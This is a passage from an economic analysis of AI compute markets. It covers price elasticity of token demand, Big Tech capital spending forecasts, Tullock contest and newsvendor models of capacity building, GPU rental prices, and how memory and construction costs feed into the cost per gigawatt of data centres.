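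The best reason to distrust the simple elasticities is what happened after the half-price offer ended. OpenAI's own price cuts remained, but the price OpenRouter's customers paid for Terra and Luna doubled. Daily use of the two models then averaged 1.38 times its level during the offer. By the table's method, this would mean that people bought more because the price had doubled. Only about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the offer used them again in the six days after it ended. In a thread on 28 August, OpenRouter (2026) attributed the higher use mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

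Perhaps those customers tested the models while they were cheap and then moved major work onto them. If so, the discount took effect only after it ended, and the response to price was larger than it appears in the table. The large customers may equally have been planning to adopt the models anyway. Six days of data is too little to tell which is true, especially since Sol went on sale at half price on 17 August.

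### The falling price of a given capability

All these estimates use the price of a token, but users care about what a token can do. For each contract a model checks, a company pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. It would pay twice as much per token for a model that needed a quarter as many, or that made fewer mistakes. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens.

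Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed fairly stable during 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Customers switched to better models as they appeared, often at the same price as the old ones. Anthropic, for example, charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

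Estimates of how fast AI prices fall each year vary widely, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. By comparison, Moore's law made computing about a hundred times cheaper per decade, according to *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a blog post that quotes the journal version of the study by Demirer and colleagues. The same passage attributes the fall in AI prices partly to models that need less computation and partly to more efficient hardware.

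The apparent elasticity depends on which price is used. OpenRouter's weekly use roughly tripled in the six months that Lisk studied. If the relevant price is the price per token, and it stayed about the same, all of that growth was a demand shift. If it is instead the price of a given capability, and that fell 10-fold a year, the price fell about 3.2-fold in six months, and an elasticity of about one could explain all the growth in tokens without any demand shift. The truth is probably between these extremes. Some of the growth must be new demand, because better models let people do things that no model could do before at any price. Other tasks had been possible for years and became cheap enough to be worth doing. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives large-scale document analysis and the sorting of customer conversations as examples of work that lower prices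 can make economical.

How much a rise in data-centre costs would affect users also depends on how fast prices are falling. Suppose the price of a given capability would fall 10-fold in a year, but more expensive data centres add 50% to the price of all tokens. The price would still fall almost 7-fold, and about two months of the usual decline would offset the increase. A business that wants the same work done next year would hardly notice it. But a user who needs the most capable model can't wait for its price to fall, and so would feel much more of the increase.

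### How companies reduced their AI bills

The heaviest users began to economise in 2026 even though prices were falling. In the spring, some companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta abandoned their rankings in May, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ara Khazarian of Ramp said that companies were making cheaper models the default for employees, especially Terra and Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet.

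In Ramp's data on American businesses that use its spending software, the most capable models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The average price paid per million tokens had fallen by 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Some of that fall came from AI companies cutting prices and some from customers choosing cheaper models. Because the average price partly reflects customers' response to price, as in Lisk's grouped products, it can't serve as the price in an elasticity calculation.

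A company can cut its AI bill substantially without using fewer tokens. After the July price cuts, a million output tokens cost $30 from Sol and $1.20 from Luna. A company that moved half of its output from Sol to Luna would spend 48% less on output for the same number of tokens. Programs called routers can make this choice automatically by sending each request to a suitable model. Ramp says its router reduces AI costs by more than 25%, according to Sacra.

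Token counts are a poor measure of demand for data centres because some models need less computation per token than others. Luna is cheaper than Sol partly, and perhaps mainly, for this reason. If higher prices lead companies to move work from large models to small ones, demand for computing capacity can fall while the number of tokens stays the same or grows. A 13.8-fold increase in Luna tokens needs much less new capacity than the same increase in Sol tokens would.

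Ramp's top 1% of firms by spending matter most here because firms like these supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. They spent about $7,200 per employee per month, compared with Stephen Byrd's figure of $11 for the median employee of a large company, and they cut that spending by nearly 10% in August. Between 1 August and early September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by 22% for Anthropic's models and 38% for OpenAI's. If prices fell by similar amounts for the largest spenders, they were still buying between 15% and 45% more tokens. Inelastic demand would make spending fall along with prices, the opposite of what happened with Terra and Luna. But these firms were deliberately changing to cheaper models, so the fall in spending may reflect tighter budgets more than a response to lower prices.

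Some flagship prices rose during the same period. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, and the price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, as the investor Tomasz Tunguz pointed out in *There's not enough AI*. The more expensive models were also better. In Ramp's data, the average price of Anthropic's tokens jumped when Fable 5 appeared, and OpenAI's jumped when Sol appeared, but both later fell back. Khazarian thought businesses would pay high prices, but not when the mid-range models were also very good.

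Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, summarised a Financial Times report with similar findings. It also included Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Customers were avoiding the most expensive model without reducing their total spending with the company.

Demand for a single flagship model looks fairly elastic because users can switch to a good substitute, often from the same seller. An increase in the cost of chips or data centres would raise the cost of every model, so users could not avoid it completely by switching. They could still save money by using smaller models that need less computation, but their response would depend mostly on whether the work was worth doing at all.

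That response may grow over several years. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, divides the effect of cheaper tokens into two parts. Companies use their existing AI systems more, and they also redesign those systems to use more computation for each task. For instance, a company might have a model write ten solutions and test them all, instead of asking for one. The paper argues that this redesign could make demand elastic enough for a Jevons effect, but it does not measure the size of the effect. Price comparisons over a few days or weeks would miss most of the redesign. If tokens became more expensive and stayed so, companies could reverse these changes by asking for fewer attempts and giving routine work to smaller models.

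## How do companies that build or rent computing capacity respond to price?

Companies that build data centres choose their sites years ahead, whereas someone who uses an AI model can switch to a cheaper one in minutes. Most of what these companies publish about their plans is a yearly total in dollars. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft after their third-quarter 2026 results. The four spent more than $210 billion in three months, 84% more than a year earlier. Based on Fitzgerald's figures, their spending for the whole of 2024 works out at about $250 billion, and Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* gives $410 billion for 2025. Their guidance for 2026 now totals between $720 billion and $740 billion.

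| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about +30% | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |

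None of the four companies has published a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta (2026) was still working on its budget in October but planned to "continue investing aggressively". According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), its spending will accelerate in the first half of 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars.

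Microsoft lowered its capex guidance for 2026 twice, both times for reasons other than price. The guidance was about $190 billion in April. In July, Microsoft began to assume that a data centre lasts 25 years instead of 15, which meant that many future leases would no longer count as capex. This lowered the guidance to $175 billion without changing the planned investment. Microsoft lowered it again in October because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late, which pushed that spending into 2027.

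Forecasts for 2027 rose through the year, but Morgan Stanley's, the best-known series, changed which companies it included. The May figures come from a Turkish summary of the bank's research, *Morgan Stanley 2027'de 1,1 trilyonu aşan yatırım alacak sektörü açıkladı*, which also gives $261 billion for 2024 and $449 billion for 2025, with Oracle included. The July figure comes from 聯合新聞網's *大摩：雲端巨擘投資將飆至1.4兆美元 Meta與亞馬遜是上修支出主力*, and the November figure from *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent*.

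| Date of forecast | Capex in 2027 | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | $951bn | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle |
| May | $1,116bn | The same five |
| July | about $1,200bn | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX |
| November | about $1,660bn | Large cloud companies and specialised data-centre operators, without leased sites |

The bank raised its forecast by 17% in May and by 9% in July, both times for the same companies. The later forecast of $1.66 trillion is much higher, but it also covers more builders, so we can't tell from it how much, if at all, expectations for the hyperscalers rose in the autumn.

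### Dearer parts and bigger plans

A higher forecast may mean more data centres or the same data centres at a higher price. 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* attributes the July revision mainly to a rise of about 20% in the cost of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and to data centres now taking up to three years to build. If GPUs make up 45% of a builder's spending, a 20% increase in their price adds 9% to the total, enough to account for the whole revision. Brian Nowak, the analyst behind the forecast, also gave reasons for building earlier, including uncertainty about policy before the 2028 presidential election and growing local opposition. Building earlier would raise spending in 2027 without changing the final number of sites.

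Of the four companies, Microsoft has separated price from quantity most clearly. In April, Microsoft (2026) expected higher component prices to account for about $25 billion of its $190 billion in spending. The same purchases would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so the price rises added about 15%. In January, Fitzgerald had estimated at least $140 billion. If that estimate included none of the price rise, roughly half of the increase since then came from higher component prices and the other half from buying more equipment.

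Over shorter periods the share can be higher. Microsoft's capex rose from $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $41 billion in the second, and the company had expected component prices to account for about $5 billion of the increase, which would be more than half.

Meta's April guidance is the closest thing to a direct observation of inelastic demand. The company raised both ends of its spending forecast by $10 billion, and Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that rising component prices were part of the reason. The share-research site Belcourt quotes Meta's explanation, which listed "higher component pricing" first and additional data-centre costs second. Meta seems to have kept its purchasing plan and accepted a cost about 8% higher. If it bought exactly what it had planned, its elasticity over those months was zero. But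 a third of the year had already passed and Meta had presumably placed many of its orders, so this is evidence of how a company responds to price after it has committed to its purchases.

The other increases are harder to interpret. Mint reported that Alphabet added $5 billion to its guidance in April because it had bought Intersect, which supplies energy to data centres. In July, Meta raised the estimated cost of its Louisiana data centre from $27 billion to $50 billion. This 85% increase in nine months is too large to attribute to component costs without knowing whether the site had also grown.

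Some of the money spent in 2026 is also for later years. Mreža's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW* reports a May estimate by Morgan Stanley's analysts that at least half of that year's capex at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta was for 2027 or beyond, because the three were buying land, power equipment and memory early. For Google, the estimate was only about 10%. The Microsoft estimate is hard to reconcile with the company's accounts, which show that two-thirds to three-quarters of recent capex went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, which it tries to install quickly. Still, early buying on anything like this scale would inflate spending in the same year that prices rose.

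Long contracts can also commit companies to future spending that they decided on at earlier prices. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its expected capex for 2026. It had also signed another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments include energy and inventory as well as computing equipment.

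### A contest in which the losers also pay

Companies racing to lead in AI spend their money even if they fall behind, unlike bidders in an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. Lee Sustar, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told clients that companies keep making these bets because the payoff from leadership seems so high. In April, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the decision to spend more but conceded that he did not have a very precise plan for how each AI product would develop.

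It is tempting to conclude that companies in such a contest will pay any price, but the standard theory implies something else. In a simple version of a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, two companies compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capacity. If the first buys q₁ units at price P and the second buys q₂, the first company's expected profit is:

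V × q₁ ÷ (q₁ + q₂) − P × q₁

The first company keeps buying capacity until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its expected winnings, which happens when V × q₂ ÷ (q₁ + q₂)² = P. If the two companies are alike, each buys V ÷ (4P) units and spends V ÷ 4. With a prize of $400 billion, each spends $100 billion whatever a unit of capacity costs. If the price doubles, their chances of winning stay the same and both buy half as much, so the elasticity of demand is exactly one.

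A contest can therefore explain enormous spending, even spending that looks wasteful for the industry as a whole, without making demand inelastic. Companies care about having more capacity than their rivals, and a price rise that affects everyone doesn't change their ranking. The result changes if a company needs some minimum capacity to train a competitive model. It will then buy that minimum unless the cost exceeds what it expects to win, in which case it drops out. The result also changes if only one company's costs rise. In the same model, if the price doubled for only one company, that company would buy 56% less.

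The way owners use their chips is also evidence that they won't sacrifice everything to win the AI race. SpaceX, which took over the AI company xAI, rents out chips originally bought to train xAI's models. The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and Google pays $920 million a month, or about $26 billion a year in total. Both companies compete with xAI. SpaceX would be unlikely to rent chips to rivals if it were convinced that having the most chips would decide the race, so it apparently valued the rent more than what xAI would have done with those chips.

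Meta made the opposite choice at first. Zuckerberg told investors in the spring that companies approached Meta almost every week, some offering to buy capacity for more than Meta had paid for it, as Patria.cz's *Meta plánuje prodej přebytečného výpočetního výkonu* reports. Meta turned them down because it expected to use the capacity itself, which implies it thought its own projects were worth more than those offers. By July it had early plans for a cloud business to sell its surplus.

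Hoffman (2026), in *Meta money grab is a plea to investors*, noted that eight months earlier Zuckerberg had said Meta's advertising and apps could profitably use much more compute than they were getting. She suggested that impatient investors had changed his mind, and she distinguished a company that discovers it has surplus capacity from one that builds capacity to resell. The surplus may not have lasted long. In September, Meta released an AI agent called Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used within six weeks. Meta has not launched it worldwide, partly because it needs so much computing power, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026).

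### The fear of building too little

On an October 2025 call described in Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025), Zuckerberg said, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." Wanting to avoid underinvestment is different from wanting to win a contest, and it does make demand inelastic.

Economists study it with the example of a newspaper seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. An unsold paper wastes its cost, and a missing paper loses a profit. When the possible profit is much larger than the possible waste, the seller should order more than the expected number of customers. The same rule applies to a data-centre company:

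chance that capacity will be enough = (revenue per unit − cost per unit) ÷ (revenue per unit − resale value per unit)

Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1, earns $3 over its life if customers want it, and is worthless if they don't. The company should build enough to have a two-thirds chance of meeting all demand. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30, that means building about 113 units. If the cost rises by 20%, the best amount falls to about 108 units, or 5% less. If the cost doubles, it falls to about 87 units, or 23% less. Both responses are well below an elasticity of one, because most of the expected demand is still worth serving at the higher cost. The increase changes only how far above or below expected demand the company builds.

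The rule depends on a wide margin. As the cost approaches $3, the company loses less by missing a sale, and at $3 it builds nothing. So in a good year, the fear of missing sales means a company hardly cuts its orders after a 20% price rise, but that fear does little to protect its suppliers' sales once revenue per unit has fallen.

Resale reduces the risk of building too much. At the original cost of $1 per unit, the company in the example would build about 125 units instead of 113 if it could recover 50 cents from each unwanted one. Zuckerberg gave the option of selling excess capacity as one reason Meta could afford its investments. Resale works when one company misjudges its own needs, but if many companies overbuild together, they'll all be looking for tenants, and rents will fall just when they need the income.

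Microsoft also protects itself by postponing its most expensive decisions. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said in July that processors make up most of the cost and have relatively short delivery times, so Microsoft could "just slow down" those purchases if demand changed. Land and buildings are a smaller part of the cost, and the company can stagger construction too. A company that expected to buy at any price would have little use for this flexibility.

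### Customers waiting for capacity

Microsoft says it is spending because it has customers it cannot serve. In April it expected to remain short of capacity through at least the end of 2026, and in October demand still exceeded supply. Year-on-year revenue growth at Azure, its cloud business, rose from 40% in the first quarter of 2026 to 43% in the second and 48% in the third. Whenever engineers freed some capacity, Azure sold it within the quarter. By the end of September, Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

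A builder with customers waiting can pass on part of a price increase. Hood said that Microsoft sells much of its new capacity under new contracts, whose prices can reflect the higher cost of components. Microsoft buys chips at higher prices because it expects to earn more from them. How long this continues depends on how customers respond to what Microsoft charges, and evidence from token buyers suggests that many of them look for something cheaper.

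A shortage also makes builders look less sensitive to price than they are. Suppose a company would like 130 server racks at the old price and 115 at a price 20% higher, but its suppliers can deliver only 100. It buys 100 in both cases. An elasticity calculated from its purchases would be zero, but the elasticity of its demand over that range is about 0.7. It would buy fewer than 100 only if the price rose further. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Mint that the hyperscalers were "having to wait, or spend more to get in". While they wait, delivery dates determine how much they build.

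In October, Microsoft lowered its spending guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because of late deliveries, including capacity that it rents from other companies. Amazon and Alphabet left their totals unchanged between July and October, and Meta raised only the bottom of its range. None of the four cited high prices as a reason to cancel an order, although an unchanged budget buys fewer components if their prices rise.

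### Cheaper chips and fuller use of old ones

Builders have also responded to price in ways that don't reduce their total spending. Most visibly, they design their own chips, which avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Amazon has Trainium, and Google has Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it has begun to sell directly to a few outside customers. Microsoft says its Maia 200 produces over 30% more tokens per dollar than the newest other chips it was using in April, which would make each token about 23% cheaper. Belcourt reports that Meta is developing more than a gigawatt of its own chips with Broadcom and is also buying from Nvidia's rival AMD.

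Even before prices rose in 2026, all of these companies had reasons to develop their own chips, and such projects take years, so they are mostly a response to Nvidia's high prices in general. They also give little protection against the memory shortage, because the hyperscalers' own AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits beside the processor. Nowak estimates that this memory could account for up to 25% of the cost of a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.

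Companies respond more directly to scarcity by making better use of the equipment they already have. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Microsoft increased the work its machines did for its Copilot assistant by over 50%. It also found underused processors and rented them out. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Such savings are useful at any time, but they're worth more when new capacity is expensive or unavailable, which gives companies a reason to put more engineers on the problem.

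### What chips rent for

A company deciding whether to buy a chip at a higher price will also consider how much it can earn from the chip. Rents for two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the newer B200, had more than doubled by October 2026, according to Ornn, which tracks the rental market. This is unusual for computing equipment, which normally loses value as better models arrive. The increase was also much larger than the 20% rise in GPU costs that Morgan Stanley reported in July.

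Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and rents for $2 an hour. If customers use it 80% of the time, it earns about $14,000 a year and pays for itself in just under three years, leaving aside electricity and other running costs. If the cost then rises by 20% to $48,000 and the rent doubles to $4 an hour, the chip earns about $28,000 a year and pays for itself in about 20 months. These prices are invented, but the proportions follow the reported ones. A builder that cared only about profit would buy more chips after these increases than before them, so purchases can grow in such a market even if every buyer is sensitive to price.

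How well this example matches the real case depends on which kind of chip rent has doubled. There are three main kinds. Customers pay a spot price for whatever capacity is free, often on condition that the provider can take it back at short notice. An on-demand price is the provider's list price for capacity that the customer can start and stop at will without losing it to someone else. A contract price applies for months or years, and the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips.

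These prices can diverge for ordinary reasons. If customers expect a chip to rent for $5 an hour over the next six months and $3 an hour over the six months after that, a fair one-year contract costs about $4 an hour. That is below the current spot price because customers expect the shortage to ease. Spot prices can also be the lowest of the three, because a training run that may stop at any moment is worth less to a customer, and a provider with idle chips gains from almost any rent above the cost of electricity. List prices change slowly, and large customers negotiate discounts from them.

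In 2026, customers rented computing capacity for less than advertised prices. This may be partly because cheap offers disappear from a marketplace as soon as someone takes them, while expensive ones stay listed. Advertised prices therefore overstate rents, but they overstate rent growth only if the gap has widened.

In early December, the spot prices of Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, were far below its list prices. This could be an early sign of surplus, since a provider with a queue of customers has little reason to sell cheaply. It could equally be the normal discount for capacity that the provider can take back, on chips that were idle between contracts. Large discounts at several providers that lasted for months and spread to new contracts would be much stronger evidence of a surplus. Hood had pointed to spot prices in July as evidence of a shortage.

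Contracts matter more than spot prices to a company planning a new data centre, because the spot market will have changed by the time the building opens years later. Large sellers, at least, are paying close attention to price. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October that the company might sell capacity to very large buyers if the price was right and would otherwise wait for a broader set of customers.

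### How much of the boom is insensitivity to price?

The four largest builders' combined capex is on course to rise 78%, from $410 billion in 2025 to about $730 billion in 2026. If higher prices added 15% for all four, as component prices did for Microsoft, a rough estimate is that they are buying 55% more equipment and construction than in 2025. The table applies the demand curve Q = A × P^(−e) to the 15% and 55% increases.

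| Elasticity | Growth in demand at unchanged prices | Purchases lost to the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 7% |
| 1 | 78% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 19% |

A single pair of prices and quantities isn't enough to determine the elasticity. But whatever it is, demand at unchanged prices must have grown by at least 55%, while the price rise would have cut purchases by no more than a fifth even if builders are quite sensitive to price. Growth in demand therefore accounts for most of the change in purchases in 2026. The 15% price rise is uncertain because Alphabet and Amazon rely more on their own chips and may have fixed more of their prices in advance. If prices rose by 30%, the four companies would still be buying about 37% more than in 2025.

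Builders' price elasticity of demand is probably well below one within a single year. Meta's decision to absorb its larger bill suggests this, as does the incentive to overbuild when margins are wide. Elasticity is likely to be higher over several years, because companies can redesign their systems, postpone chip orders or rent out what they own. The 2026 figures don't show how much higher, because rents rose faster than chip costs, so builders had little reason to cut back.

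A year in which data centres became more expensive while rents fell would be the real test of how these companies respond to price. Processors and other short-lived equipment made up about three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter, and Hood says the company could stop buying these most quickly.

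## What does a data centre cost, and does a dearer one make computation dearer?

Estimates of the cost of building and equipping one gigawatt of AI data centre range from about $30 billion to $60 billion. Much of the spread arises because analysts assume different chips, but they also measure capacity differently. Some count only the power used by servers, while others count the site's total power, which includes cooling and is typically about 1.3 times as high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

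Morgan Stanley estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $35 billion with Nvidia's GB200 chips, $39 billion with the improved GB300 and $49 billion with Vera Rubin, the newest, according to the German article *KI-Ausbau 2027*. Nvidia sells all three in racks, which are cabinets that link 72 processors. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein also arrived at $35 billion in 2025, based on $5.9 million for each GB200 rack and its share of the site. Nvidia had given investors a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought reflected later chips. Morgan Stanley's estimate for Vera Rubin is just below that range.

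Bank of America also estimates $49 billion, but as an average for the whole market, according to CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. It estimates $57 billion for data centres that specialise in AI. Bloomberg estimates much less, about $30 billion for a hypothetical site near Abilene, Texas, according to *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The table shows both in billions of dollars per gigawatt, with a dash where an item has no separate figure.

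| Part | Bank of America, average | Bloomberg, Texas site |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, with their chips and memory | 31.4 | 17.1 |
| Networking | 4.8 | – |
| Other computing equipment | about 2 | – |
| Electrical equipment | – | 3.0 |
| Cooling | – | 1.7 |
| Reserve for overruns | – | 2.8 |
| Everything else, including the building | about 10.8 | about 5.4 |
| Total | 49 | about 30 |

Bank of America's last item includes the electrical equipment and cooling that Bloomberg counts separately. Bank of America puts most of these, such as generators, switchgear and chillers, at between $0.1 billion and $1.1 billion each. The two estimates differ on the cost of computing equipment, but their totals for everything else are fairly close, at about $11 billion and $13 billion.

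Morgan Stanley's figure for everything outside the racks is higher. It has risen from $11 million to $13 million per megawatt to a new range of $16 million to $19 million ($16 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt). The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield supports the newer range. Its average for a modern American or Canadian site without AI chips is $17.6 million per megawatt, though individual sites range from $8.9 million to $23.3 million, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. The *Midyear Outlook* from CBRE, another property firm, gives a slightly lower range of $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding builds.

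Power infrastructure is the largest part of Cushman & Wakefield's average cost, at 21%, or about $3.7 million per megawatt. The building's structure and groundwork account for 17%, the reserve for overruns 16% and land 7%. Cushman & Wakefield does not list labour separately, presumably because each of the other items includes it.

### Why the parts became dearer

The price of a rack has risen much faster than the cost of a gigawatt. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs a large cloud company $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. That is an increase of 95%, while the cost of a gigawatt rose by 26%. A Vera Rubin rack uses more power, so a gigawatt can power fewer of them. If everything outside the racks costs about $17.5 billion per gigawatt, the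 rest of Morgan Stanley's estimated cost for each generation would cover roughly 5,400 GB300 racks or 4,000 Vera Rubin racks.

Memory accounts for much of the increase. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* puts the memory in a Vera Rubin rack at $2.0 million, 435% more than in a GB300 rack, which implies about $370,000 for the older rack. Multiplying by the number of racks gives a rough memory cost per gigawatt of $2 billion for the older generation and $8 billion for the newer one, which explains $6 billion of the $10 billion difference between them. But a GB300 rack bought today would also contain memory at today's prices, so part of the difference would not be due to the change of chip.

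The shortage began with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI processors need. Manufacturers make HBM on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM, so when they switch lines to HBM, they make less ordinary DRAM (S&P Global, 2026). Analysts expected Samsung's revenue per unit of ordinary DRAM to rise by 116% in 2026. The major producers also chose to expand more slowly than they could have because they preferred profit to volume, which IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls "deliberate supply discipline".

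Memory prices were still climbing steeply in the spring. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 58% to 63% in the second quarter alone, and that prices of NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, would rise 70% to 75%. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a smaller DRAM increase of 13% to 18% for the third quarter, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) put the expected increase for the fourth at 10% to 15%. Compounded, these forecasts imply that DRAM prices about doubled between the first and last quarters of 2026.

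Large buyers have some protection from rising memory prices because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of the memory that customers buy, according to TrendForce research reported in MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. TrendForce also put the industry's DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion in the third quarter, 24.5% more than in the second. If prices rose by 13% to 18%, manufacturers sold only about 6% to 10% more memory, so most of their extra revenue came from higher prices.

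HBM prices responded later because suppliers set them once a year, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). In June, TrendForce expected them to multiply in 2027. By November, it forecast $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the newest type, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of it, or 2,304 gigabits, which would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. A one-gigawatt data centre has about 290,000 processors, so the difference between the lowest and highest prices is about $1.7 billion, or 3% to 4% of the total cost. A steep rise in HBM prices alone would therefore make a data centre more expensive without greatly changing its economics.

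TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) says that DRAM and NAND will take 47% of the major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, whereas Morgan Stanley's rack estimate implies that memory is about a sixth of the cost of a Vera Rubin site. Some of the gap may be real, because cloud companies also buy memory for ordinary servers and the price of an AI processor already includes its HBM. But TrendForce expects total capex to grow by 50% in 2027. If memory's share also rises from 47% to 68%, spending on everything else must fall by about 9%, in a year when builders are moving to more expensive processors and paying more for electrical equipment. That seems unlikely, so the 68% figure is probably too high.

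Costs outside the racks have risen more slowly, but faster than prices in general. Cushman & Wakefield found that construction costs per megawatt, excluding chips, rose 21% from late 2024, compared with general inflation of about 5%. At the firm's current average cost, that increase adds about $3 billion to the cost of a gigawatt of capacity. From December 2021 to early 2026, the price of switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, rose 60%. Copper rose 46%, generators and motors 33%, cooling equipment 32% and transformers 29%. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) attributes the higher costs to scarce power and land, a shortage of skilled workers and long waits for equipment.

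Wages have risen too. Jacobs reports in *Big Tech's $8 trillion AI bet* that pay at electrical and wiring contractors rose 6.5% in the year to April 2026, compared with 3.6% for all private-sector workers. Even if labour were half of the cost outside the racks, a 6.5% rise in pay would add only about 1% to the cost of a gigawatt.

Morgan Stanley's figures show a cost increase of about 45% for the same part of the site, more than twice the increase in Cushman & Wakefield's. Some of that increase probably comes from a change in the kind of building, because newer AI racks pack more power into less space and need liquid cooling. The cost of building an ordinary data centre would have risen less.

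### What the money buys

A gigawatt measures how much electricity a data centre can draw, and customers have no use for that in itself. They want computation, so the more useful figure is:

cost per operation = cost per gigawatt ÷ operations per gigawatt

Morgan Stanley's estimate of the cost per gigawatt rises by 40%, or $14 billion, from GB200 to Vera Rubin. If a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips can do twice as many operations, the cost per operation is 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7 of what it was, a fall of 30%. Computation would become more expensive only if operations per gigawatt rose by less than 40%. That threshold is 11% from GB200 to GB300, and 26% from GB300 to Vera Rubin.

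Whether a new chip passes the test depends partly on the number format. FP8 stores each number in eight bits and FP4 in four. Four-bit arithmetic is faster but less precise. It is often precise enough to run a finished model, but it is harder to use for training one. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell costs more than custom AI chips* lists Morgan Stanley's scores for performance per watt as 6.0 for GB300 in FP8, and 6.8 in FP8 and 19.5 in FP4 for Vera Rubin.

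The cloud company CoreWeave has also measured an early Vera Rubin rack on real work, running the open-source language model DeepSeek R1 in four-bit precision. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared the results with their own tests of the older racks. Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as many at 200 tokens per second.

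The next table combines each measure with Morgan Stanley's 26% increase in the cost of a gigawatt, assuming that chips receive the same share of a site's power in both generations.

| Measure, from GB300 to Vera Rubin | Work per gigawatt | Cost per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, both in FP8 | 1.13 times | 11% higher |
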